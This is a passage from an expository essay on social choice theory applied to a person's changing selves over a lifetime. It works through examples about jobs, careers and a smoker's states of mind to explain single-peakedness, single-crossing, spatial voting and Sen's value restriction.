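The person's preferences are single-peaked over hours and over days at home, but the three jobs still form a cycle. If the employer let the person combine hours and days at home freely, no combination would beat the median of each, 30 hours and two days. However, that result depends on the simple way the points add up, and no one is offering that job.

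Extending single-peakedness to two dimensions does not solve the problem. Elkind and colleagues consider a version with two lines, in which a slice may not rank an option below two others if that option lies between them on both lines. With four options or fewer, one can always choose the lines so that no option lies between two others on both, and the condition then permits every order, including the rotated ones. With three lines, the same holds for up to 16 options.

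A 64% majority threshold is a partial substitute for the median result in several dimensions. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that when preferences are spread regularly, no alternative can reach 64% against the average voter's favourite. Preferences over a life with three or four long phases are unlikely to be spread so regularly, and in the job example each majority in the cycle is two thirds, which exceeds 64%.

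One could also restore the line by asking the person about hours alone, with pay, place and colleagues held equal. Conitzer discusses both framing the options to make single-peaked preferences likely and requiring voters to report such preferences, and calls the merits of each debatable. For someone choosing a job, the answers would be consistent, but they would be about jobs that differ only in hours, and the actual jobs differ in other ways too.

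## A steady shift from pay to free time

Jobs that differ in several respects don't always produce a cycle, even when no single line of jobs suits every slice. Consider three jobs with scores from 0 to 10 for pay and for free time. Job a scores 10 for pay and 0 for free time, b scores 4 and 3, and c scores 0 and 10. Over five equal decades, a person gradually comes to care more about free time. If w is the weight on free time, a slice values a job at

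(1 − w) × pay + w × free time.

This gives 10 − 10w for a, 4 − w for b and 10w for c.

| Decade | w | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 0.1 | 9 | 3.9 | 1 | abc |
| Thirties | 0.3 | 7 | 3.7 | 3 | abc |
| Forties | 0.55 | 4.5 | 3.45 | 5.5 | cab |
| Fifties | 0.7 | 3 | 3.3 | 7 | cba |
| Sixties | 0.9 | 1 | 3.1 | 9 | cba |

From their forties on, the person prefers c to both other jobs, so c beats each of them by three decades to two. They prefer a to b through their forties, so a beats b by the same margin. The majority order is c, then a, then b, which is the person's order in their forties.

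The median result doesn't apply because each job is the person's last choice at some time, so these preferences aren't single-peaked on any line. The person ranks c last in their twenties and thirties, b last in their forties, and a last after that.

### Single-crossing preferences

Preferences between pairs of jobs follow a simpler pattern, with each reversing only once. The person prefers a to b until their fifties, and prefers a to c and b to c until their forties.

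Preferences are *single-crossing* if one can order the slices so that the preference between any two options reverses at most once along the order. For any two options, all the slices that prefer one then come before all the slices that prefer the other. The reversal can come at a different point for each pair, but Saporiti and Tohmé emphasise in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule* that the same order must work for every pair.

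The single-crossing condition comes from the economics of taxation, where James Mirrlees and Kevin Roberts introduced it in the 1970s. If a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everybody poorer should prefer it too, because they gain more from redistribution. Economists later proposed several other conditions under which a majority winner exists. *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* (Gans and Smart, 1996) showed that a number of these either imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it.

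### Why the middle slice's order wins

The *middle slice* is the one at which the running total of shares along the sequence passes one half. The slices before it make up less than half of the life, and so do the slices after it. Adding the middle slice to either group therefore gives a majority.

Suppose the middle slice prefers x to y. If some earlier slice and some later slice both preferred y to x, the preference between x and y would reverse at least twice, but a steady shift reverses it at most once. So all the earlier slices or all the later slices agree with the middle slice, and together with it they form a majority for x. The same holds for every pair, so the majority relation is the middle slice's order, which is transitive.

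This is the representative voter theorem. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, defines a representative voter as someone whose every strict preference is also the majority's, and notes that the median voter doesn't generally qualify. Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee that a representative voter exists. In an earlier example, they led to the majority order bcad, which the person never held.

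The proof works whatever share of the selves holds each order. *The single-crossing property on a tree* (Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko, 2014) states more generally that majority rule stays transitive however many voters hold each order. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that removing or copying voters doesn't matter either. With rotated orders, leaving out some early years of a life could create a cycle, but here it can't.

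Leaving out years can still change which slice is in the middle. If the twenties are left out, four decades remain, with the forties and fifties in the middle. Both rank c first but they disagree about a and b, so a and b tie. If the thirties are left out too, the majority order becomes cba. In general, when the running total reaches exactly one half at the end of a slice, an option beats another only if both middle slices prefer it, and the strict wins still can't form a cycle.

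### Why each pair changes places only once

The difference in value between a and b is (10 − 10w) − (4 − w) = 6 − 9w, which changes from positive to negative at w = 2/3. The difference between a and c is 10 − 20w, which changes sign at w = 1/2, and the difference between b and c is 4 − 11w, which changes sign at about w = 0.36. Each difference is linear in w, so it crosses zero at most once. As w rises from 0 to 1, the order changes from abc to acb, then to cab, and finally to cba.

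The same is true of any two jobs, because the difference in their values is (1 − w) times the difference in pay plus w times the difference in free time. Adding a hundred more jobs with scores for pay and free time couldn't create a cycle, because the slice with w = 0.55 would still be in the middle and its order would settle every comparison between jobs.

Jean-Michel Grandmont generalised this idea. *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (Demange, 2011) explains that one order lies *between* two others if it agrees with them on every pair about which they agree. Preferences are *intermediate* if a slice whose weight lies between two others always has an order between theirs. For example, the order is acb at w = 0.45 and cba at w = 0.7. Both rank c above b, as does every slice with a weight between them. A linear difference makes preferences intermediate, because a linear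 function that is positive at two points is positive everywhere between them.

When a single number such as w describes each slice, intermediate preferences are single-crossing. Grandmont's *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (1978) also allows several numbers per slice, but the majority result then needs a much stronger condition. There must be a central point such that every line through it, or every plane in three dimensions, has half of the slices on each side. The majority relation is the preference order at that point.

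Usually, every point has a line through it that leaves a majority of voters on one side. If three equal phases lie at the corners of a triangle, for example, some line through any point leaves two corners on the same side. Demange adds that changing one voter's preferences is typically enough to bring cycles back.

### Ideals that move along a straight line

If all the slices lie on one straight line, though, Grandmont's condition holds however many dimensions the space has. Suppose a person has an ideal job, described by its hours, its days at home, its commute and any number of other features, and prefers jobs that are closer to the ideal. Let the ideal be p + td, where p is the starting point, d is the direction of change and t is how far the change has gone. If u and v are two jobs, and the person loses value in proportion to the squared distance from the ideal, then u's advantage over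 v is

|p + td − v|² − |p + td − u|² = 2(p + td)·(u − v) + |v|² − |u|².

The dot means multiplying matching features and adding the results. The squares of t cancel, so the advantage is linear in t and changes sign at most once. Geometrically, the ideals equally far from u and v form a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and a straight path crosses either at most once.

*Convex Choice* (2024) studies preferences that are single-crossing along every direction in a multidimensional space, and finds that utilities linear in the person's characteristics always have this property.

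A straight path requires all the features to change in step. When the ideal hours are halfway to their final value, the ideal days at home must be halfway too. If the hours change first and the days at home later, the path bends and the guarantee no longer holds.

How distance is measured also matters. The points rule from the earlier cycle among three jobs counts ten hours of difference as much as one day at home. Job D has 20 hours a week and two days at home, while job E has 60 hours and three days at home. The ideal moves along a straight line, gaining four hours for each day at home it loses.

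| Ideal | Points lost by D and E | Better job | Squared distance of D and E | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 hours, 4 days | 3.4 and 3.6 | D | 5.96 and 7.76 | D |
| 38 hours, 3 days | 2.8 and 2.2 | E | 4.24 and 4.84 | D |
| 42 hours, 2 days | 2.2 and 2.8 | D | 4.84 and 4.24 | E |
| 46 hours, 1 day | 3.6 and 3.4 | E | 7.76 and 5.96 | E |

The ranking of the two jobs reverses once with squared distances, which count ten hours as one unit, and three times with points, although the ideals are the same.

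### A weight that rises and falls

The person's weight on free time doesn't have to rise steadily. Suppose it is 0.3 in their twenties, 0.7 in their thirties when they have small children, 0.1 in their forties when they are saving for the children's education, 0.55 in their fifties and 0.9 in their sixties. In date order, their rankings are abc, cba, abc, cab and cba, so a and b change places three times.

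The majority order is still cab, because these are the same five orders and their dates don't affect the count. The proof requires a sequence in which each pair changes places at most once, and sorting the decades by w gives one. The only difference is that the middle slice is now the person's fifties. Someone can therefore change their mind back and forth all their life without creating a cycle, as long as only w changes.

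The sequence can be found without knowing w. Elkind and colleagues show that if the orders are all different, at most one sequence works, apart from its reverse. For any slice, the slice that ranks the most pairs differently from it must be at one end. The others then follow in order of how many pairs they rank differently from the end slice. For example, abc differs from cab on two pairs and cba differs from cab on one, so abc is at an end. Compared with abc, cab differs on two pairs and cba on three, which gives the sequence abc, cab, cba. If some pair changes places twice in a sequence found this way, the preferences aren't single-crossing.

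### Why one dimension is not enough

The slices of any life can be ordered by date, so having such an order does not rule out a majority cycle. If a person holds the rotated rankings abc, bca and cab one after another, a and b change places twice. Every other sequence also has a pair that changes places twice. Only abc ranks a above c, only bca ranks b above a, and only cab ranks c above b. A slice that is alone in how it ranks some pair must come first or last, since otherwise that pair would change places twice. All three slices would therefore have to come first or last, which is impossible.

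A cycle can occur even when the slices differ only in a number that rises steadily. Suppose a couple's income grows over three equal phases while they raise several children, and they want to buy one home for the whole period. They can choose a district with weak schools and low taxes, average schools and moderate taxes, or excellent schools and high taxes.

- On a low income, they rank the districts weak, average, excellent, because they can't spare the money for taxes.
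- On a middle income, they rank them average, excellent, weak.
- On a high income, they rank them excellent, weak, average. Without excellent schools they would pay for private ones, so they would rather not pay moderate taxes as well.

A couple who always agree can be treated as a single person. Weak beats average, average beats excellent, and excellent beats weak, each in two phases out of three, so majority voting among the phases cycles. Income alone determines how the couple rank the options, but their preference between weak and average reverses twice as income rises. A guarantee against cycles requires that the preference between any two options reverse at most once.

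A second influence can have the same effect. Clearwater and colleagues observe that lining up voters by income may stop working if the state subsidises families with children, because the number of children then also affects which tax rate a voter prefers. Voters with the same income can instead be lined up by number of children. But a person's income and number of children usually both change over a life, so lining up all the slices by either one alone may not work.

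### Compared with single-peaked preferences

Single-peakedness limits the shape of each slice's preference order, so once the line of options is fixed, one can check it one decade at a time. Single-crossing can only be checked for all the decades together because it limits how the slices' orders differ from one another, and adding a phase that was overlooked at first may break it.

Neither single-crossing nor single-peakedness implies the other. Elkind and colleagues use the orders in the pay example, abc, cab and cba, to show that single-crossing preferences need not be single-peaked. Conversely, suppose a person always prefers working weeks of 30 and 40 hours to weeks of 20 and 50, but changes their mind about whether 30 or 40 is best and whether 20 or 50 is worst. Over four phases, they hold all four combinations of these opinions. All four orders are single-peaked. But a sequence in which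 each opinion changes at most once can include at most three of them, so the preferences aren't single-crossing.

The earlier example of the working week satisfies both conditions. In the sequence twenties, fifties, thirties, forties, sixties, no two lengths of week change places in the person's ranking more than once. The thirties are in the middle, so the majority order was the person's order in their thirties.

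If single-crossing preferences aren't single-peaked, at least one option is no slice's favourite. To see why, suppose each of three options is some slice's favourite, and that the slice favouring x comes before the one favouring y, which comes before the one favouring z. If a slice after y's ranked y last, it would prefer x to y, and x and y would have changed places twice. If a slice before y's ranked y last, it would prefer z to y, and z and y would change places twice. Single-crossing allows each pair to change places at most once, so no slice ranks y last, and the preferences are single-peaked with y in the middle.

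In the pay example, b is never the person's favourite. If b scored 6 for both pay and free time, it would be their favourite in their forties. The orders would then be single-peaked, and the majority order would be bca.

With more than three options, single-crossing also allows fewer orders than single-peakedness on a given line. Each new order in the sequence must reverse at least one pair that hasn't changed before. Five options form ten pairs, so single-crossing allows at most 11 orders, while single-peakedness allows 16. For ten options, the limits are 46 and 512. Barberà and Moreno (2011), in *Top monotonicity*, describe a weaker condition that covers both kinds of preferences.

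### Departures from a settled outlook

Clearwater and colleagues prove that the slices can lie on a branching tree instead of in a single sequence, as long as a single cut separates the slices that prefer x to y from those that prefer y to x. Demange obtains the same result for intermediate preferences.

Their example has four orders, which could belong to a person with a settled outlook who departs from it in three ways. The settled order is acbd. In one phase the person holds abcd, which reverses b and c. In another they hold dacb, which moves d to the top, and in a third they hold cbad, which moves a below c and b. Each departure is alone in its view of some pair, so it would have to be at one end of a sequence, and a sequence has only two ends. But on every pair at most one of the four phases disagrees with the settled order, so the settled order wins each comparison by at least three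 to one if the phases are equally long.

If only the three departures count, the majority order is still acbd, even though the person didn't hold that order during any of them. So a tree rules out cycles even when some slices are missing, but the majority order may not belong to any of the slices that vote.

### What speaks for the middle slice

When the slices do form a sequence, majority voting lets the middle slice make every choice between pay and free time that the same weights govern. These choices include which job to take, whether to work overtime, and whether to move closer to work. The main argument for this is that the middle slice's ranking is a compromise, in that whenever the slices at the two ends rank two options the same way, the middle slice does too.

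Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021) make the idea of a compromise precise in *Is the preference of the majority representative?* They prove that the majority relation has the smallest total disagreement with the voters' orders, just as the median of a set of numbers has the smallest total distance from them. In the pay example, the five decades make three comparisons each, or 15 in total. The majority order, cab, disagrees with six of these. The next best orders, acb and cba, disagree with seven, and abc disagrees with eight. The result also holds if some pairs matter more than others. For example, cab would still have the smallest total if the comparison between a and c counted ten times as much as each of the other two.

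The person has also lived by the middle slice's order. They may remember their reasons for it, which would make it easier to accept than an order calculated from several phases.

Bhattacharya and Gravel also cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes of vote in the right direction. The theorem supports the middle slice less than it seems to, because whether all the years of a life should be treated alike is part of the dispute.

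### What speaks against it

The middle slice can be very short. Suppose someone has w = 0.1 for 24 years, w = 0.55 for two years and w = 0.9 for another 24. The majority order is cab, the order the person holds in the two middle years, so two years out of fifty determine every choice between pay and free time. Those two years may have been an unsettled period in which the person thought about work less carefully than at any other time.

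Without the two years in between, a small difference in how long each outlook lasts can reverse the majority order. If the person has w = 0.1 for 24 years and then w = 0.9 for 26, the majority order is cba, and the selves from the first 24 years lose every comparison. If the change came two years later, the order would be abc. A person who spends nearly half their life with one outlook can reasonably object that the order should give it some weight.

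In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) object to using majority voting to combine rankings by several criteria. If someone asks a hotel website to weight price at 60%, reviews at 30% and location at 10%, majority voting ranks the hotels by price alone. They argue that a criterion with a weight of 51% should have 51% of the influence, not all of it. They propose choosing the order with the smallest average squared number of disagreements with the criteria's rankings. When preferences are single-crossing, this amounts to taking the average position in the sequence instead of the median position.

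The orders abc, acb, cab and cba of the three jobs can be numbered from 0 to 3. In the original example the average position is (0 + 0 + 2 + 3 + 3)/5 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the result is again cab. But if the person has w = 0.45 for 51% of their life and w = 0.9 for the other 49%, the first outlook gives acb, in position 1, and the second gives cba, in position 3. Majority voting chooses acb, and so job a. The average position is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, which rounds to 2 and gives cab, and so job c. Job c seems the better answer, because the first outlook only slightly prefers a to c, by 5.5 to 4.5, while the second prefers c by 9 to 1.

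Averaging, however, chooses c although the person preferred a for 51% of their life. It is also more sensitive to faulty memory than the median is. If someone remembers caring slightly less about pay in all their earlier years than they did, the average could shift, but the median would move only if one of those years passed the middle.

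## From pay to family to public service

A single weight that shifts between pay and free time can't produce a cycle. But many people's priorities shift among more than two values, and then majority voting can cycle even if each change is small. Suppose someone scores three careers on pay, time for family and public service. Career a scores 2, 0 and 1, career b scores 1, 2 and 0, and career c scores 0, 1 and 2. Each of the person's successive selves divides a total weight of 1 among the three values and ranks the careers by their weighted scores.

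The person starts work at 20 caring mostly about pay. Family becomes their main concern in their late thirties, and public service at about 50. The table gives typical weights for each phase.

| Age | Weights on pay, family, service | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Order | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–36 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.3 | abc | 16 |
| 36–37 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.65 | bac | 1 |
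| 37–49 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1 | bca | 12 |
| 49–50 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.35 | cba | 1 |
| 50–66 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | cab | 16 |

Each new order differs from the one before by a single swap of neighbouring careers, the smallest possible change. Yet majority voting over the 46 years cycles, with a beating b by 32 years to 14, b beating c by 29 to 17, and c beating a by 29 to 17.

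No cycle is possible before the person turns 50, because the first four orders are single-peaked with b in the middle. If only the years since 20 count, the majority order at 50 is abc. The fifth order, cab, completes a set of three rotations with abc and bca. Once the person has held it for more than four years, c overtakes a and the majorities form a cycle.

### Why two careers change places twice

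Let p, f and s be the weights on pay, family and service. Then a is worth 2p + s and b is worth p + 2f, so a's advantage over b is p + s − 2f. Since the weights add up to 1, this equals 1 − 3f, and the person prefers a to b whenever family has less than a third of the weight. In the same way, they prefer b to c when service has less than a third, and c to a when pay has less than a third. Majorities therefore prefer a to b, b to c and c to a exactly when each of the three values has less than a third of the weight more than half of the time.

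The weight on family rises above one third at 36, when b overtakes a, and falls back below it at 50, when a overtakes b again. On a straight path, the weight could cross one third at most once. If the person had moved directly from pay to service, with family at 0.1 throughout, they would have held abc, then acb, then cab, and no cycle could have arisen, however long each phase lasted.

We can also find the detour by counting swaps. The first and last orders, abc and cab, disagree about two pairs, so two swaps would have been enough. The person made four, because a and b changed places and then changed back. If the number of swaps equals the number of pairs on which the first and last orders disagree, no pair has changed back, and a cycle is impossible.

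One-way change of this kind is almost the only pattern that guarantees that one of the slices holds the majority order. Puppe and Slinko (2015) prove in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* that the only exception is a special set of four orders, such as the four combinations of two independent opinions about the working week.

### How long the phases must last

The cycle does not depend on the exact dates. If the pay and service phases last 16 years each and each transition takes one year, the cycle appears whenever the family phase lasts less than 30 years. More generally, the cycle requires the pay phase and the service phase each to be shorter than the other two long phases combined, and the family phase plus the two transition years to be shorter than the pay and service phases combined.

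A life without long phases can avoid this cycle. Suppose the weights move at a constant speed from pay to family and on to service. The person then holds the five orders for times in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 1 : 1. The middle order gets twice as much time because the person holds it both while the weights approach family and while they move away from it. Now b beats both a and c by four sixths of the time to two sixths, c beats a by the same margin, and the majority order is bca.

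Changing at a constant speed does not always prevent a cycle either, because the result depends on which careers are on offer. Suppose the person follows the same steady path over 50 years, starting with all the weight on pay, reaching all the weight on family after 25 years and ending with all of it on service. Let a now score 4, 0 and 3 on pay, family and service, let b score 1, 2 and 0 as before, and let c score 0, 1 and 4. The person prefers a to b while family has less than 60% of the weight, b to c while service has less than 20%, and c to a while pay has less than 20%. Each preference holds for 30 of the 50 years, so the three majorities of 60% form a cycle.

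### Ideals on a map

Theorists of voting met the same difficulty with voters who disagree about several issues at once. They usually represent each voter's ideal as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and assume that voters prefer options closer to their ideals. The first three careers fit this model. The squared distance between a slice's weights w and a career's scores x is

|w|² + |x|² − 2w·x,

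where w·x is the career's weighted score. For a given slice, |w|² is the same for every career, and |x|² is 5 for all three careers, so the career with the highest weighted score is also the nearest. Because the weights add up to 1, the slices all lie on a flat triangle with pay, family and service at its corners. Elkind and colleagues draw a similar map, with three voters and three options in a plane, to show that the rotated orders need only two dimensions.

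Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich showed in 1972 when majority rule is transitive over all the points of such a map. There must be a centre, which Grandmont later used for other preferences, such that every line through it has at least half of the voters on each side, counting those on the line. If u is nearer to the centre than v is, then at least half of the voters lie on the far side of the centre from v, and all of them prefer u. The majority therefore ranks options by their distance from the centre.

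On a straight path, the middle slice is the central point, and any outlook that fills more than half of a life is also the central point. In other cases, a central point exists only if the phases balance around it. Suppose a person's settled weights on pay, family and service are 40%, 40% and 20%. One departure takes them to 60%, 30% and 10%, and another of the same duration takes them to 20%, 50% and 30%, which is exactly as far in the opposite direction. A second such pair takes them to 50%, 20% and 30% and to 30%, 60% and 10%. The settled outlook is then the central point, and its ranking wins even if that outlook lasts only a few years. The two departures in a pair can differ somewhat in duration, but if their directions are even slightly off from opposite, there is no longer a central point.

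Demange considers conditions of this kind so strong that they will most likely fail, and a person's life seems no more likely to meet them than an electorate. A person who moves from pay to family to service at a constant speed has no centre. By symmetry, the only possible centre gives 50% to family and 25% each to pay and service, but the weight on service exceeds 25% for only three eighths of the time, and a centre requires half.

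McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, without a centre, a chain of majority choices can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The theorem covers any voting rule that always makes exactly one side win when voters split into two opposing camps. Voting by shares of time is such a rule as long as no group of slices makes up exactly half of the span.

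With the weights in the table, every slice in the majority for career c over a prefers it by 0.7 points, and the same holds for b over c and for a over b. Suppose each change of career lowers all three scores by half a point. A majority of slices still favours moving from a to c, then from c to b, and then from b to a. The person ends up back in career a, but 1.5 points lower on each of pay, family time and service, which every slice regards as worse. Whoever decides which careers to compare, and in what order, has more influence over the result than any of the slices.

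### Asking for more than half

Requiring more than a simple majority can restore a stable choice. The two-thirds limit on cycles of three options has a counterpart that depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of options. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, report a theorem that Greenberg proved in 1979. In n dimensions, there is always an option that no other can defeat if a challenger needs more than n/(n + 1) of the votes. This threshold is one half on a line, two thirds in a plane and three quarters in three dimensions. The worst case has n + 1 voters with equal weight at the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A life divided equally between pay, family and service is this worst case in a plane. If careers can combine the three values freely, two of the three phases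 would prefer another career to whichever one the person chooses.

Oddly, adding a fourth phase can ensure that some option has no majority against it. If the options lie in a plane and a person has four equally long phases, a majority needs three of them, or 75% of the time. This is more than two thirds, so Greenberg's theorem guarantees such an option. If one phase lasts 11 years and the others 10, two phases can form a majority, and the theorem no longer guarantees such an option.

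Such an unbeaten option may only tie with some of its rivals. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) consider an even number of voters, at least four, who prefer nearer options and have a single unbeaten option in the interior of the space. They show that, from any starting point, some finite series of majority choices leads to that option. A person with four equal phases could therefore reach it through pairwise choices, although other series might keep cycling.

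Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% rule guarantees more than Greenberg's theorem because it holds in any number of dimensions, but it needs strong assumptions about how the voters' ideals are distributed. As Crès and Ünver summarise them, the ideals must fill a bounded, convex region, with no holes or dents, and their density must be concave after a suitable transformation, which rules out separate clusters.

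A theorem in geometry explains why a challenger to the average voter's favourite stays below 64% under these conditions. Everyone who prefers the challenger lies on the challenger's side of a line through the average ideal. *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the logarithm of the density is concave, any line through the average ideal has at least 1/e of the ideals, about 36.8%, on each side. The challenger can therefore win at most 63.2%. If the ideals are spread evenly over a triangle, at least 4/9 lie on each side, and the challenger can win at most 55.6%.

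These assumptions might nearly hold for a person who fluctuates in all directions around a settled outlook. They fail if someone's values develop along a curved path, because such a path is not a convex region. They can hold if the path is straight, but then an ordinary majority is enough.

In the career example, the person's weights over the 46 years average about 35% for pay, 30% for family and 35% for service. If careers could combine the values in any proportion, one with slightly less time for family would beat this average slice's favourite in 32 of the 46 years, or 70%, which is above the 64% limit. The steady path at constant speed also breaks the limit, since a challenger to its average slice's favourite can win almost two thirds of the vote. Among the three actual careers, the average slice prefers a, which loses only to c. Because c wins 63%, a is narrowly unbeaten under the 64%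 rule, but the theorem did not guarantee this.

The careers on offer may matter more than the threshold. Crès and Ünver point out that political parties don't offer every combination of policies, since ideology ties positions on many issues together. They show that when the options vary in only a few randomly chosen directions, even Greenberg's worst case needs little more than half of the votes once there are many issues. That result requires one more voter than there are issues, so it needs many voters when there are many issues, and a life rarely has dozens of distinct phases. But if all the available careers lie on one straight line, with each step up in pay taking away the same amount of family time and service, every slice's preferences are single-peaked along that line, so no cycle can arise, however much the person's own path bends.

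### Ranking by one value at a time

Another way to deal with several values is to separate them. People who disagree about industrial policy as a whole might still have single-peaked preferences about growth, employment and the environment taken one at a time. List (2002), in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, examines this possibility, which he finds in the work of the political theorist David Miller. He assumes that each voter ranks the options separately on every dimension and that the rankings on each dimension are single-peaked. He looks for a method that combines these rankings into one overall order and meets Arrow's conditions about unanimity and about ranking two options independently of the others, applied to all voters and dimensions at once.

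Some methods meet these conditions without making any voter a dictator, but every one makes one dimension dominant. If all voters rank x above y on that dimension, the method ranks x above y, however they rank the two on the other dimensions.

The career example almost exactly fits the case in the first half of List's proof. Suppose all voters agree within each dimension. Their rankings are then trivially single-peaked, and each dimension behaves like one voter. Since the dimensions can have any rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to them, and one must be a dictator. In the career example, every slice at every age agrees that the careers rank abc on pay, bca on family, and cab on service. These are the rotated orders again, now among the values instead of the slices.

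The second half shows that the dominant dimension, say pay, still prevails when the voters disagree on the others. Suppose all voters rank x above y for pay, and all place a third option, z, between x and y for pay and above both on every other dimension. Then x ranks above z because of pay, as the first half established, and z ranks above y because everyone prefers it on every dimension. Therefore x ranks above y. Since the ranking of x and y cannot depend on z, it holds without z as well.

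Separating the values can prevent any one period of life from dictating the result, but only by letting one value dictate it. List describes methods that rank options by majority on the most important dimension and use the others to break ties. He thinks this is defensible when the voters agree on which dimension matters most. The three selves in the example agree on everything except that. The self at 25 would put pay first, the self at 45 family and the self at 60 public service, so no fixed ranking of the values would satisfy all three.

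List also notes that one can sometimes avoid the problem by deciding each dimension separately. Someone might choose their volunteering separately from their job, for example, but choosing a career usually means deciding on several dimensions at once.

The remaining way out requires more than rankings. In earlier work, List found that methods without a dictator or a dominant dimension become possible if one can compare strength of preference both between voters and between dimensions, and that neither comparison is enough alone. The weights in the example already allow comparison between dimensions, because they set how much family time makes up for a loss of pay in any given year. They don't determine whether a point of pay at 25 matters as much as a point of family time at 45.

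## A smoker in three states of mind

Priorities among pay, family and public service shift over decades, but a smoker can change their mind about cigarettes many times in a year. In *Natural history of attempts to stop smoking* (2014), 152 smokers who planned to quit within three months phoned an automated system every night for 12 weeks. They received no treatment, and 60% moved more than once between smoking as usual, cutting down and not smoking. Relapse is common even with help, and in the Korean study *Patterns and predictors of smoking relapse among inpatient smoking intervention participants*, 337 of 463 people relapsed within a year.

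Suppose a smoker can keep smoking (S), cut down (D) or quit (Q). A doctor asks what to help with, and the smoker wants to give a single answer.

### Relapse between two states

In the simplest kind of relapse, the smoker moves back and forth between two orders. When the craving is strong, they rank the options SDQ, and when they feel determined, they rank them QDS. If the craving is strong 60% of the time, all three pairwise votes go 60% to 40% in line with SDQ, so that is the majority order.

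Two orders can never produce a cycle. Where they agree about a pair, the vote is unanimous, and where they disagree, the order with the larger share wins. The majority relation is therefore the order with the larger share, however many times the smoker relapses. If the shares are equal, every pair on which the orders disagree is a tie.

The size of the shares is open to dispute in this case. A smoker who smokes with regret may only be giving in to temptation, like Pettigrew's atheist Bill. In the nightly calls, people often intended not to smoke, or to quit, but then made no attempt. If intentions show what a person prefers, some of the days they smoked belong to the slice that wants to quit, and that slice may have the larger share after all.

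### A third state

Suppose the smoker has three states of mind. The addicted slice most wants to keep smoking as before and least wants to quit. The moderate slice most wants to cut down to a daily ration, but would rather quit than keep smoking as before. The all-or-nothing slice most wants to quit, but would rather keep smoking as before than cut down.

| State of mind | Order | Share | S or D? | D or Q? | Q or S? |
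|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addicted | SDQ | 40% | S | D | S |
| Moderate | DQS | 25% | D | D | Q |
| All-or-nothing | QSD | 35% | S | Q | Q |
| Majority | none | | S, 75% | D, 65% | Q, 60% |

In majority votes, continuing to smoke beats cutting down, cutting down beats quitting, and quitting beats continuing to smoke. With two states of mind, one slice had more than half of the time and so decided every vote. Here no slice has more than half, and a different pair of slices forms the majority in each comparison.

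The second and third outlooks resemble things that smokers hear or say. Shahab (2025), in *The 'not a puff' rule*, tells British stop-smoking advisers that up to 95% of lapses lead to relapse, and that the rule has better outcomes than gradual quitting. A smoker who accepts this may well see no point in cutting down. By contrast, *Potential Explanations for Conflicting Findings on Abrupt Versus Gradual Smoking Cessation* cites surveys in which smokers found it appealing to cut down before stopping, and a review of 22 randomised trials in which gradual and abrupt quitting had similar success. But these studies compare two ways of quitting, whereas in the example cutting down is a final outcome. They make the outlooks plausible but don't show that any smoker holds all three orders.

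A third state of mind need not create a cycle. If the moderate slice ranked the options QDS instead of DQS, support for cutting down over quitting would fall from 65% to 40%, and the majority order would be QSD.

The cycle also depends on the all-or-nothing slice's second choice. S, D and Q lie on a line from many cigarettes a day to none, and the addicted and moderate slices have single-peaked preferences along it, like those in the working-week example. The all-or-nothing slice doesn't, because it ranks the middle option last. If it ranked the options QDS, cutting down would beat smoking on with 60% of the vote and quitting with 65%.

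This slice's first choice is to quit under either order, so a complete record of the person's first choices would look the same whether the majorities formed a cycle or cutting down won outright. So would a record of the cigarettes smoked by someone who acted on those choices. To learn the orders, one has to ask the person, in each state, what they would want if their first choice were impossible.

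### Value restriction

Amartya Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, found a condition that covers both the harmless cases and the single-peaked ones. Preferences are *value-restricted* if every set of three options includes one that no slice ranks first among the three, or one that no slice ranks second, or one that no slice ranks last. The excluded place can differ from one set of three to the next.

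The orders SDQ, QDS and QSD pass because no slice ranks D first. No slice ranks Q second either, but one exclusion is enough. The orders in the table, SDQ, DQS and QSD, fail because each option comes first in one order, second in another and last in the third.

Sen's theorem says that majority voting is consistent for value-restricted preferences, and it generalised several earlier conditions. Each of these excludes one kind of place:

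- With single-peaked preferences, the middle option of any three on the line is never last.
- With *single-caved* preferences, which are single-peaked preferences turned upside down, the middle option is never first. A smoker for whom cutting down is always a compromise, and never the ideal, has preferences of this kind.
- With *group-separable* preferences, one can split any set of options into two groups so that every slice prefers all of one group to all of the other. Of any three options, one is then never second.

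A group-separable smoker might rank quitting best or worst depending on their mood, and separately change their mind about whether smoking on is better than cutting down. Their possible orders are SDQ, DSQ, QSD and QDS. These are not single-peaked, because each option is last in at least one of them, and they are not single-crossing, because they combine two independent opinions in all four ways. But they can't produce a cycle. The same share of selves prefers quitting to smoking on as prefers it to cutting down, so quitting either beats both or loses to both.

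### Why only rotated orders matter

For strict orders, value restriction amounts to a ban on three rotated orders. Puppe notes that Ward introduced this ban in 1965, before Sen's paper, as the absence of a Latin square, a grid where every option appears once in each row and each column. The theorem is that a set of orders guarantees a transitive majority relation whatever the share of each order, ties aside, if and only if it contains no three rotated orders on any three options.

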